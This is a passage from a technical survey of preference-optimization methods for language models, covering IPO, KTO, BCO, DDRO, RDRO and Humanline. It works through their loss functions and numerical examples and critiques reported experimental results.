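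The exact IPO solution changes gradually with τ. With a uniform reference policy, A, B and C get probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, IPO's policy is also nearly deterministic.

In another experiment, the paper reports that DPO reduced the probability of a response that never wins, C, to zero at every τ, while IPO reduced it gradually as τ fell. The dataset as printed cannot produce this result, because it contains only two comparisons, one won by A and one by B, so neither method's loss depends on C. The general claim still holds for a response that appears in the data and always loses. If the dataset also includes one comparison that C loses to A, DPO drives C's probability to zero, while IPO leaves it at 0.23 at τ = 1.

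Hu and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a similar three-response problem with preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and are never unanimous. At a very small τ, both methods put all the probability on the best response. At a large τ, both returned to the reference policy. DPO's failure to respond to τ therefore comes from one-sided data.

The last experiment in the IPO paper uses four responses. Each row below gives the probabilities that annotators prefer one response to each of the others.

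| | vs y1 | vs y2 | vs y3 | vs y4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| y2 | 0.01 | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | 2.25 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picked y4 but DPO picked y1, and they attribute DPO's result to the 99% preference for y1 over y2.

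This does not follow from the table if all pairs are equally common. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by total wins, and y4 has far more than y1. The exact fit gives y4 a reward about 0.85 higher than y1's, so at τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, DPO gives y4 a probability above 0.999. IPO also favors y4, but less strongly, with a probability of 0.78. Even an objective that directly averages the log-odds ranks y4 first, with an average of 0.82 against 0.60 for y1.

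Uneven data could explain the reported result, because the fit also depends on how often each pair was compared. The fit ranks y1 first once the y1–y2 pair appears about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs, whereas IPO would still narrowly rank y4 first. A small sample in which y1 won unusually often by chance could also have produced the reported result. The example can illustrate how a near-unanimous pair distorts DPO when it dominates the data, but it is not evidence that DPO generally favours responses that win one comparison by a wide margin.

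### IPO still has a pointwise reward

IPO does not assume that scores explain the annotators' choices, but its optimal policy still reweights the reference policy by a score for each response, its average win rate against μ. IPO does not need Bradley–Terry because this score exists for any preference function, but the score discards the same information about individual pairs as a Bradley–Terry score does.

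With unlimited data and independent pairs drawn from the same μ, IPO and unrestricted DPO rank the responses identically and differ only in how far they move the policy. For example, in a symmetric three-way cycle with uniform μ, both leave the reference policy unchanged.

IPO therefore limits the strength of the training signal but does not resolve cycles. Resolving cycles requires changing the opponent, for example by replacing the fixed μ with the policy being trained, as some self-play methods do.

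### What the loss does not control

The IPO objective limits the KL divergence, but the loss controls only ratios between responses in the data. In an example from the paper's appendix, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, but μ produces only y1 and y2. The loss then fixes the ratio of π(y1) to π(y2) and leaves π(y3) free.

Suppose annotators always prefer y1 and τ = 1, so the ratio should be e^0.5, or about 1.65. Two policies can both have this ratio, and therefore the lowest possible loss, but differ greatly in KL divergence. One gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.415, 0.252 and 0.333, and its KL divergence is 0.02. The other gives y3, which nobody has judged, a probability of 0.99, and its KL divergence is 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three responses.

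Azar and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if μ and the reference policy can produce exactly the same responses. The loss is then a convex quadratic function of the logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities, and its only flat direction is adding the same number to every logit, which does not change the policy. For a finite dataset, uniqueness requires a chain of comparisons linking every possible response. Two responses per prompt link only those two, so the probability of every other response depends on how the network generalises and when training stops. The loss also allows the probabilities of both recorded responses to fall together, as long as the gap between them stays on target.

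#### Pairs that stay misranked

IPO adds its target of 1/(2τ) to the reference policy's existing preference. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. At τ = 0.1, IPO can overcome a log-ratio of at most 5. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a factor below one, so longer responses usually have much lower probabilities, and a difference in length alone can produce a log-ratio above 5.

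DPO has no such limit in theory, but its advantage in practice is small. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful responses. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

It is unclear whether every pair should be corrected. In the same experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but the win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Chen and colleagues suggest a target that depends on the reference policy's log-ratio for each pair. This would correct more rankings, but it would also make the policy fit more mistaken labels, which IPO's fixed target guards against.

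#### Prompts the model already handles well

Hu and colleagues object that both DPO and IPO can move a policy away from a reference policy that is already optimal. When the two policies are equal, the log-ratio gap is zero, and changing the policy can almost always lower both losses. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer y1 to y2 and the reference policy already chooses y1 60% of the time. At τ = 1, IPO raises this to 62% and DPO to 69%. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if any loss in a broad family containing both improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, it also moves the policy away from the optimum on prompts where the reference policy is already optimal.

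Here "optimal" means the policy produces responses in proportion to people's preferences. If the aim is to produce the most preferred response as often as possible, moving from 60% to 62% is an improvement. So the objection applies mainly where diversity matters.

The paper's alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), includes a squared loss that resembles IPO's. This loss compares π(y_w) / (π(y_w) + π(y_l)) with a weighted average of the same fraction under the reference policy and the annotators' preference. In the example, the reference fraction and the annotators' preference are both 60%, so the policy does not change. In a synthetic test with one well-handled and one badly handled prompt, EXPO was the only method tested that preserved the policy on the first while improving it on the second.

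Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that constraints common in ordinary training, such as early stopping and weight decay, break the exact correspondence between losses like IPO's and the KL-penalised objectives they are derived from. An IPO run that stops early may still produce a good model, but the formula for the optimal policy does not describe that model exactly.

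### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the individual tokens. The IPO derivation uses this sum, but some implementations divide it by the response's length, which changes what τ means.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used averaged log-probabilities for its IPO baseline, with τ = 0.8 (the paper writes β) and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. For DPO it used τ = 0.1 and a learning rate ten times higher. With averaging, τ = 0.8 gives a target gap of 0.625 per token, or 125 in summed log-probabilities for two responses of 200 tokens. This allows far more movement than the original IPO loss at τ = 0.1, which has a target of 5, despite the larger τ.

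Averaging also weakens the link to the theory. Chen and colleagues note that there is no clear way to sample from a length-normalised distribution, so the averaged quantities do not describe the policy that produces the text. The choice between averaging and summing also affects measured accuracy. On one dataset of human comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained with DPO ranked 54% of pairs correctly by averaged log-probability and 42% by summed log-probability.

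There is little direct evidence on how the choice affects IPO's results, since Viano and colleagues changed the learning rate and τ at the same time. But a good or poor result for "IPO" is hard to interpret unless we know which version was trained.

### Adding ratings and constraints

With one label per pair, IPO gives every comparison the same target, whether the preferred response was barely better or far better. Viano and colleagues address this with ratings. Their Ratings IPO adds each response's rating to the reward in the objective, which changes the target for the log-ratio gap to

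1/(2τ) + (rating of y_w − rating of y_l) / τ₁.

A smaller τ₁ gives the ratings more weight. With τ and τ₁ both at 0.1, a rating difference of 2 raises the target from 5 to 25, while a pair with equal ratings keeps the target of 5. Using the ratings therefore weakens IPO's limit on each comparison, because a mistaken rating can now move the policy a long way.

Viano and colleagues compared the methods on three models with seven or eight billion parameters each, using ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset. On average, Ratings IPO had a lower win rate against the starting models than Ratings DPO, which makes the same change to the DPO loss. They tested bad ratings only on the DPO version. When they swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in up to 30% of the data, performance hardly changed at τ₁ = 0.1 but fell quickly at τ₁ = 0.025. So ratings can help, but the weight on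 them has to reflect how accurate they are.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends IPO to cases where a response can be preferred but harmful. Annotators judge which of two responses is better and which has the higher cost, for example because it is less safe. The policy should maximise how often, on average, its responses are judged better, while keeping how often they are judged to have the higher cost below a limit.

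The method, primal-dual IPO (PD-IPO), combines the two win rates into a single reward, a(y) − λ · c(y), where a is the win rate on quality, c is the win rate on cost, and λ is the weight on cost. Suppose one response has a = 0.7 and c = 0.8, and another has a = 0.4 and c = 0.3. At λ = 0.5 the combined rewards are 0.30 and 0.25, so the first response scores slightly higher. At λ = 1 they are −0.1 and 0.1, so the second, safer response scores higher.

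The algorithm first trains an IPO policy for quality alone. In each round, it then trains a policy whose log-ratio gaps equal those of the IPO policy minus λ/τ times the difference in cost. After each round, it raises λ if the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers λ if the policy is below it. The final output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

Wei and colleagues prove that the mixture approaches the best policy within the limit as the numbers of rounds and comparisons grow. For this guarantee, the algorithm needs more data than ordinary IPO because it estimates both win rates for each response by repeatedly comparing it with samples from the reference policy. In their language-model experiments, they did this for a fixed set of sampled responses per prompt. The error bound also grows with the largest ratio between the trained and reference probabilities, which can be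 very large when τ is small. Because quality and cost are both average win rates against the reference policy, PD-IPO handles cycles the same way IPO does.

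## KTO: learning from single responses marked good or bad

DPO and IPO need two responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better. Users of a deployed chatbot usually give simpler feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the one answer they saw. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on such labels directly. Each training example consists of a prompt, one response and a label of good or bad.

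### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes how people choose between uncertain outcomes, such as gambles for money. Its value function converts an outcome z into the value a person attaches to it:

v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z ≥ z0, and v(z) = −λ · (z0 − z)^α if z < z0.

The reference point z0 separates gains from losses. In experiments from 1992, the median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values and z0 = 0, a gain of $100 has a value of 58 and a gain of $200 has a value of 106, which is less than twice as much because of diminishing sensitivity. A loss of $100 has a value of −129, more than twice the magnitude for a $100 gain, because of loss aversion.

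In KTO, the outcome is the implied reward r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power function with the logistic function σ because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The logistic function keeps the reference point and is steepest there, so sensitivity still diminishes as the outcome moves away from it in either direction, but unlike the power function, it eventually levels off.

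KTO retains little loss aversion. Its two weights, λ_D for good ("desirable") responses and λ_U for bad ones, depend on the label rather than on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss. Both equal 1 by default. When the numbers of good and bad examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that the reverse may hold for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

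Prospect theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people overestimate the chance of rare, extreme outcomes. KTO omits it because people never see the full distribution of a model's possible answers.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the family if one can write it, up to a constant, as the average of

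a · v( r(x, y) − E[r(x, y')] ),

where r is the implied reward, possibly rescaled, and v is a function that never decreases. The expectation is the reference point, an average reward over responses y' from some chosen distribution. The coefficient a can differ between examples but must not depend on the policy. DPO fits this form with v = log σ and the rejected response as the only y'.

The definition is loose, requiring neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. The proof that PPO qualifies uses a mixture of the trained and reference policies, in whatever proportion makes the reference point zero. IPO doesn't fit the definition the way DPO does, because its squared loss falls and then rises as the log-ratio gap grows.

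To test whether belonging to the family of human-aware losses affects performance, the paper compared two members, DPO and an offline variant of PPO, with two methods outside the family. One outside method trains on texts labelled good or bad and asks for a good one at test time. The other combines a margin between preferred and rejected responses with ordinary language modelling. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every model size, but the difference was significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The four methods also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the form shared by the human-aware losses caused the difference.

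The PPO variant gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, without using a reward model. It still matched DPO on every model except the largest, which suggested that a binary signal might be enough.

### The loss, term by term

With τ for the parameter that the paper writes as β, the loss for one example is

- λ_D · [1 − σ(τ · (r(x, y) − z0))] for a good response;
- λ_U · [1 − σ(τ · (z0 − r(x, y)))] for a bad response.

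The loss falls when the probability of a good response rises, which increases r, or when the probability of a bad response falls, which decreases r. A larger τ makes the loss curve steeper around the reference point, so it flattens closer to that point.

In theory, z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy for the prompt, which equals the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. Computing it would require sampling from the model during training. To avoid this, KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. For example, log-ratios of −3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 average −0.5, so z0 would be 0.

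Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched pairs because real pairs often contain responses that someone picked as clearly good or bad, with unusually large rewards. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. All prompts in a batch share one estimate, which measures how much the model's predictions for unrelated text have changed. If the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the good examples, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and they suggest setting z0 to 0 to save computation.

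KTO can also work with other estimates of the reference point. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) applied KTO to a model that refines all parts of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Their reference point was the average implied reward of the actual examples in the batch. An AI judge preferred the trained eight-billion-parameter model to its starting version 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another.

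KTO treats the reference point z0 as a constant when computing the gradient, so z0 changes how much each example counts but not the direction in which it moves the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that if the model raises a good response's reward in a blunt way, the KL term rises too and no progress results. The loss may stay the same in that case, but the gradient still raises the response's probability. Nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference policy as the KL penalty in RLHF does.

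#### Two worked examples

Suppose τ = 0.1, z0 = 2, both weights are 1, and training has raised the log-probability of a good response by 7, so r = 7. The scaled distance from the reference point is 0.1 · (7 − 2) = 0.5, and the loss is 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38.

If training has lowered the log-probability of a bad response by 8, then r = −8. Its scaled distance from the reference point is 0.1 · (2 + 8) = 1, and its loss is 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. A bad response with r = 1 has become more likely, but r is still below the reference point of 2, so its loss is 0.475, slightly less than the loss of 0.5 at the reference point.

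The derivative of the loss with respect to r has size λ · τ · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), where u = τ · (r − z0). This is 0.0235 for the good response with r = 7 and 0.0197 for the bad one with r = −8.

### Examples that stop counting

The factor σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) is largest at the reference point and falls toward zero on both sides. The corresponding factor for the logarithmic loss −log σ(u), which has the same form as DPO's loss, falls toward zero only on the side where the model already does well. The table compares the two factors for a good response.

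| Scaled distance u | KTO | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO can avoid fitting wrong labels. A response labeled good may be mislabeled if its implied reward is very negative, and KTO learns little from such an example. The current version of their paper proves that an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its reward, measured from the reference point, goes to plus or minus infinity. The proof assumes that the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded.

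The loss can't distinguish a correct proof that is unusual and hard to learn from a mislabeled response, so the model learns little from either. The KTO paper acknowledges this risk of underfitting and recommends a smaller τ and more passes over the data. For a response whose reward is 50 below the reference point, the factor that scales the gradient is 0.007 at τ = 0.1 and 0.235 at τ = 0.01.

The filter also has no effect at the start of training, because all implied rewards and z0 are zero and every example counts equally. An example loses weight only after updates on other examples have moved its probability far in the direction opposite to its label. At τ = 0.1, a scaled distance of −3 means a log-ratio 30 below the reference point, which a 300-token response reaches if each token becomes about 10% less likely on average. The paper doesn't test whether KTO filters out wrong labels deliberately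 added to a dataset.

### A threshold instead of a share

Suppose many annotators label the same response and a share q of them call it good. With z0 fixed and u as above, the expected loss is

q · λ_D · [1 − σ(u)] + (1 − q) · λ_U · [1 − σ(−u)].

Since 1 − σ(−u) = σ(u), this equals

q · λ_D + [(1 − q) · λ_U − q · λ_D] · σ(u).

With both weights equal to 1, the expression becomes q + (1 − 2q) · σ(u). If q is above one half, the coefficient of σ(u) is negative, so the loss keeps falling as u grows and KTO raises the response's probability. If q is below one half, KTO lowers it. If q equals one half, the loss is constant and the labels have no effect.

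Cross-entropy, the usual loss for pairwise preference models, is instead lowest when σ(u) = q, so the model learns the share itself.

KTO's expected loss for a response has no finite minimum unless annotators are evenly split on it. The loss pushes the response's implicit reward toward infinity whether 51% or 99% of annotators like it, although the push is about 50 times weaker at 51% for the same distance from the reference point. A real policy can't follow every push, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one.

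KTO pushes a response up if its approval rate q exceeds λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). With weights λ_D = 1.5 and λ_U = 1, this threshold is 40%.

If the labels come from splitting preference pairs, with the preferred response marked good and the other bad, then q, the chance that a response is labeled good, is its average win rate against the comparison policy. KTO with equal weights raises responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers the rest. IPO uses the same win rates but moves each response in proportion to them.

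### The experiments

Most of KTO's evidence comes from preference pairs split into single responses, with the preferred response marked good and the rejected one marked bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive, because a rejected response can be good and a preferred one bad.

The largest experiment covered Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, all trained on a combination of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the target responses for supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference.

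Without prior fine-tuning, DPO made answers much longer, and the models often invented further turns of the conversation. KTO kept the length roughly constant. Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with fine-tuning followed by KTO.

#### Mathematics and other benchmarks

In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, for one pass on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI judgements. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It also shows the effects of changing parts of the loss.

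| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with logarithmic value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO without a reference policy | 47.5 | 51.6 |

KTO also had a higher win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (12.5% against 7.8%), but it scored lower on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 against 36.5).

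Results from the logarithmic and linear versions support the idea that the flat ends of the curve help, but some of the smaller differences may be noise. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of half a point, as would happen if the test had 200 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 13.5-point gap between KTO and DPO would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the 4 points that KTO lost without z0 could easily be chance.

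The results for the weights are also uneven. With λ_U = 1, a λ_D of 1.33, which is within the recommended range, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score to 45.4. The loss-averse setting λ_D = 0.75 lowered it only to 50.6, while 0.5 lowered it to 30.5. Jindal and colleagues provide some independent support for emphasizing good examples. When they removed part of their data, performance depended more on the good examples than on the bad ones.

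#### Fewer good examples

To test whether KTO depends on its examples coming from matched pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded increasing shares of the good examples before training a Llama model with seven billion parameters. After they removed 90%, the data contained one good response for every ten bad ones. With λ_D = 13.33 and λ_U = 1, the model trained with KTO on this data still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

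These weights lower the threshold to 7% approval, which is reasonable here because good labels are rare only because most were deliberately removed. A response that 43% of annotators liked before the removal would have about 7% good labels afterwards. But if users actually dislike most of a model's answers, the same weights would make the model more likely to give answers that more than nine in ten people reject.

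The clearest test of KTO on unpaired data used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with responses written by volunteers. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept one response per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%, and trained Mistral 7B on the remaining data with KTO. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers over the fine-tuning targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the responses and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% intervals are about ±3.7 points and overlap, so the test shows that KTO can match DPO with far less data, but not that it is better.

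Human judges saw a larger difference. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred KTO's answers over the target answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a significant gap. They agreed with GPT-4 on about two thirds of the cases.

### What a good or bad label means

A label on a single response depends on where the judge sets the cut-off between good and bad, and AI judges set it inconsistently. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 models to rate responses one at a time, ten times each. Even for the most consistent judges, about one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that response. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in only 50.1% of pairs and rated the two responses equally in another 42.5%. Any cut-off would give both responses in a tied pair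 the same label, losing the information about which is better.

In some applications, a response labelled bad may be perfectly competent. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to write like a particular person by labelling that person's texts good and other people's texts bad. The other people's texts are competent answers to the same kind of task, so a method like KTO penalises skills that the model should keep. To correct for this, they subtract a fraction of the loss that the person's own texts would incur if they were labelled bad. They report better results than with KTO or the related method BCO on five writing tasks.

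### Testing the theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two further theorems to explain why KTO can beat DPO on the same data. They revised the theorems' wording and proofs in the current version of the paper.

One theorem concerns contradictory preferences. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, a share p of annotators prefers A, and the rest prefer B. DPO's optimal policy then satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ) · π_ref(A) / π_ref(B).

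If the reference policy favours B strongly enough, the optimal policy still favours B, even though the majority prefers A. For example, with p = 0.6, reference probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and τ = 1, its ratio of A to B is 1.5 · 0.43 = 0.64, so A gets a probability of 0.39. KTO with equal weights always raises A relative to B, because A's share of good labels (60%) is above the threshold and B's (40%) is below it.

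The example depends on a large τ. At τ = 0.1, the usual setting, the first factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. The ratio becomes 24.7 and A gets probability 0.96. For the minority response to win at this τ, the reference policy would have to favour it by more than 58 to 1. Such a ratio is unlikely between two short answers but can occur between two long ones.

The theorem also compares two different things, DPO's final policy and the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's updates also raise A's probability, from 0.3 to 0.39 in the example, and then stop. KTO's updates never change direction, whatever the value of z0, so with unlimited training A's probability would approach one. This holds at every τ, and for a majority of 51% as well as 60%. KTO avoids the minority outcome because its ideal policy ignores the reference policy. Azar and colleagues criticised DPO for ignoring the reference policy when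 the data is unanimous. In practice, fading gradients and early stopping limit the effect.

The other theorem states that two reward functions can produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, but different human values in KTO's sense. For instance, adding 1 to every reward raises every σ(τ · (r − z0)). Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that maximising the likelihood of preferences does not necessarily maximise value, and suggest that this may explain KTO's larger lead among human judges.

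The theorem holds only because it assumes the reference point z0 stays fixed when the rewards change. But KTO defines z0 as an average reward, so if the rewards rose by 1, z0 would too, and the values would stay the same. The theorem therefore does little to explain KTO's results.

### BCO: a classifier in place of a value function

If the labels are good and bad, an obvious alternative is to train the model as an ordinary classifier. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the implied reward, scaled by τ, as the classifier's score and minimise cross-entropy. Write s_w and s_l for the scaled rewards of a preferred and a rejected response. The argument for BCO is that cross-entropy is always greater than the DPO loss:

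−log σ(s_w − s_l) < −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l).

In the proof, the product (1 + e^(−s_w)) · (1 + e^(s_l)) expands to 1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l)) plus the positive terms e^(−s_w) and e^(s_l). Without those two terms, the product's logarithm would be exactly the DPO loss.

The bound can be far from tight. With s_w = 3 and s_l = 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 but the cross-entropy is 1.36. To tighten it, BCO subtracts a shift δ from both rewards. The best shift for one pair is the midpoint, here 2, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.63 and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. For unpaired data, BCO uses the midpoint between the average rewards of the good and bad examples, smoothed over time.

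Minimising an upper bound doesn't necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the DPO loss is minimised by a scaled reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. Splitting each pair into one good and one bad response gives A 60% good labels and B 40%. A classifier free to fit both shares would score A at 0.41 and B at −0.41, which still ranks A higher but doubles the gap.

BCO also corrects for differences between the prompts in the good and bad sets. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-down labels will be on code, and training could teach it to avoid code. BCO estimates the probability that each prompt comes from the good set and multiplies the loss of a bad example by the corresponding odds. A bad answer gets a weight of 0.25 if that probability is 0.2, and a weight of 4 if it is 0.8.

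Jung and colleagues compared the methods on StableLM with 1.6 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. On Anthropic's preference data, KTO improved the win rate about half as much as DPO did. Cross-entropy with the shift did better than DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. They also built three datasets in which each response had only its own label, good if it had the top helpfulness score and bad otherwise. KTO did not improve StableLM on two of them, while BCO improved both models on all three. In an ablation, StableLM's win rate against GPT-3.5 was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both.

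These results conflict with the KTO ablation, where a logarithmic value function was much worse than the standard one. The choice of reference point and the learning rate may each explain part of the difference. Jung and colleagues trained every method at 10⁻⁶, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO needs a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's and recommend 5 · 10⁻⁶ as a starting point.

### DDRO and RDRO: matching the good responses

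Neither KTO nor BCO has a proof that the policy approaches a specified target as the number of labels grows. Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), which Rei Higuchi and Taiji Suzuki proposed in 2025, has such a proof. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) explains why DDRO is unstable and proposes a variant, RDRO.

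Both methods assume that the labelled responses come from the reference policy and that annotators mark a share α of them good, the same share for every prompt. If q(y) is the probability that response y gets a good label, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of good responses as

p⁺(y) = π_ref(y) · q(y) / α.

The aim is to make the policy equal to p⁺. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the policy converges to p⁺, a property called statistical consistency. The proof requires neither the Bradley–Terry model nor a value function.

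The target improves only modestly on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between A, which 80% of annotators call good, and B, which 40% call good. Then α = 0.6, and the target assigns probability 0.67 to A and 0.33 to B. The share of good labels rises from 60% to 67%, whereas always choosing A would give 80%. KTO would push A up and B down without limit. Consistency guarantees that the policy matches the distribution of approved responses, not that it finds the best one.

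DDRO learns the ratio p⁻(y) / p⁺(y), which is a response's probability among bad responses divided by its probability among good ones. This ratio can grow without limit for responses that almost never appear among the good ones, which causes sudden jumps in the gradient. The practical version of DDRO applies an extra function to the loss to reduce these jumps, but the consistency proof doesn't cover the modified loss.

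RDRO instead learns the ratio p⁺(y) / π_ref(y), which can't exceed 1/α. With T = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), the gradient on a good example is proportional to (1 + α) · σ(T) − 1. It raises the response's probability until π(y) / π_ref(y) = 1/α, then reverses. At α = 0.5, training can at most double the probability of a response. The gradient on a bad example never reverses, so it keeps lowering the response's probability, although it shrinks as that probability falls.

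Takahashi and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models on two datasets. UF-G has one response per prompt, and MIX-14K consists of split pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two of the models.

| | Qwen 3B, UF-G | Qwen 3B, MIX-14K | Llama 8B, UF-G | Llama 8B, MIX-14K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 7.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 13.9% |
| DDRO | 7.9% | 8.5% | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| RDRO | 8.9% | 8.8% | 17.3% | 17.1% |

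RDRO's advantage over KTO is largest for the biggest model on unpaired data, where KTO should be most useful. On MIX-14K, the three methods were close on every model except Llama 8B. But all three used a learning rate of 5 · 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what the KTO paper recommends for models of this size, so the comparison may understate KTO's performance.

The results don't confirm the theory behind RDRO either. The responses came from existing datasets, not from the Qwen and Llama models used as reference policies, so the assumption behind the consistency proof didn't hold. Takahashi and colleagues also acknowledge that the share of good responses can vary between prompts. RDRO still worked, and its results changed little with α, which suggests that the bounded gradient matters more than the exact target.

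### Online training and the missing weighting function

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with KTO, takes up the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, which describes how people perceive probabilities. It argues that training should use responses at the frequency people perceive rather than their true frequency. For example, a person might treat a 20% chance of the best outcome as if it were 30%. Under this theory, fresh samples from the model are closer to the perceived distribution than old data from other models. That would explain why online training works better than training on responses collected beforehand, as in the original KTO experiments.

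The method modifies KTO or DPO by replacing the reference policy at regular intervals, often at every step, with the policy from one step earlier. It also limits the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48, which approximates the distortion in perceived probability.

Liu and colleagues tested this on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For online training, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The best and worst responses became a pair, which KTO split into a good and a bad example. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

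| | KTO, length-controlled | KTO, raw | DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 17.4% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Offline, humanline | 22.2% | 14.7% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Online | 22.5% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Online, humanline | 22.8% | 18.8% | 26.8% | 23.6% |

The humanline version of offline KTO almost matched online KTO on length-controlled win rate. Its raw win rate hardly improved because its answers became about 15% shorter. When the offline responses came from a Gemma model instead, the raw win rate rose from 15.3% to 20.3%. DPO scored higher than KTO in every row of the table, so KTO's earlier lead over DPO doesn't extend to this setting.

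The experiments give only limited support to the psychological explanation. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, and the limit on probability ratios closed the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues also assume, without measuring it, that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as they misjudge the probabilities of monetary outcomes.

Updating the reference policy at every step also keeps the two policies at most one step apart, so the implied rewards stay near zero and few examples reach the flat parts of the curve, where their influence on training fades. This fading was supposed to protect KTO from wrong labels. KTO improved on the length-controlled measure even though the updates largely remove that protection.

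## Nash-MD: seeking a policy that no other policy beats

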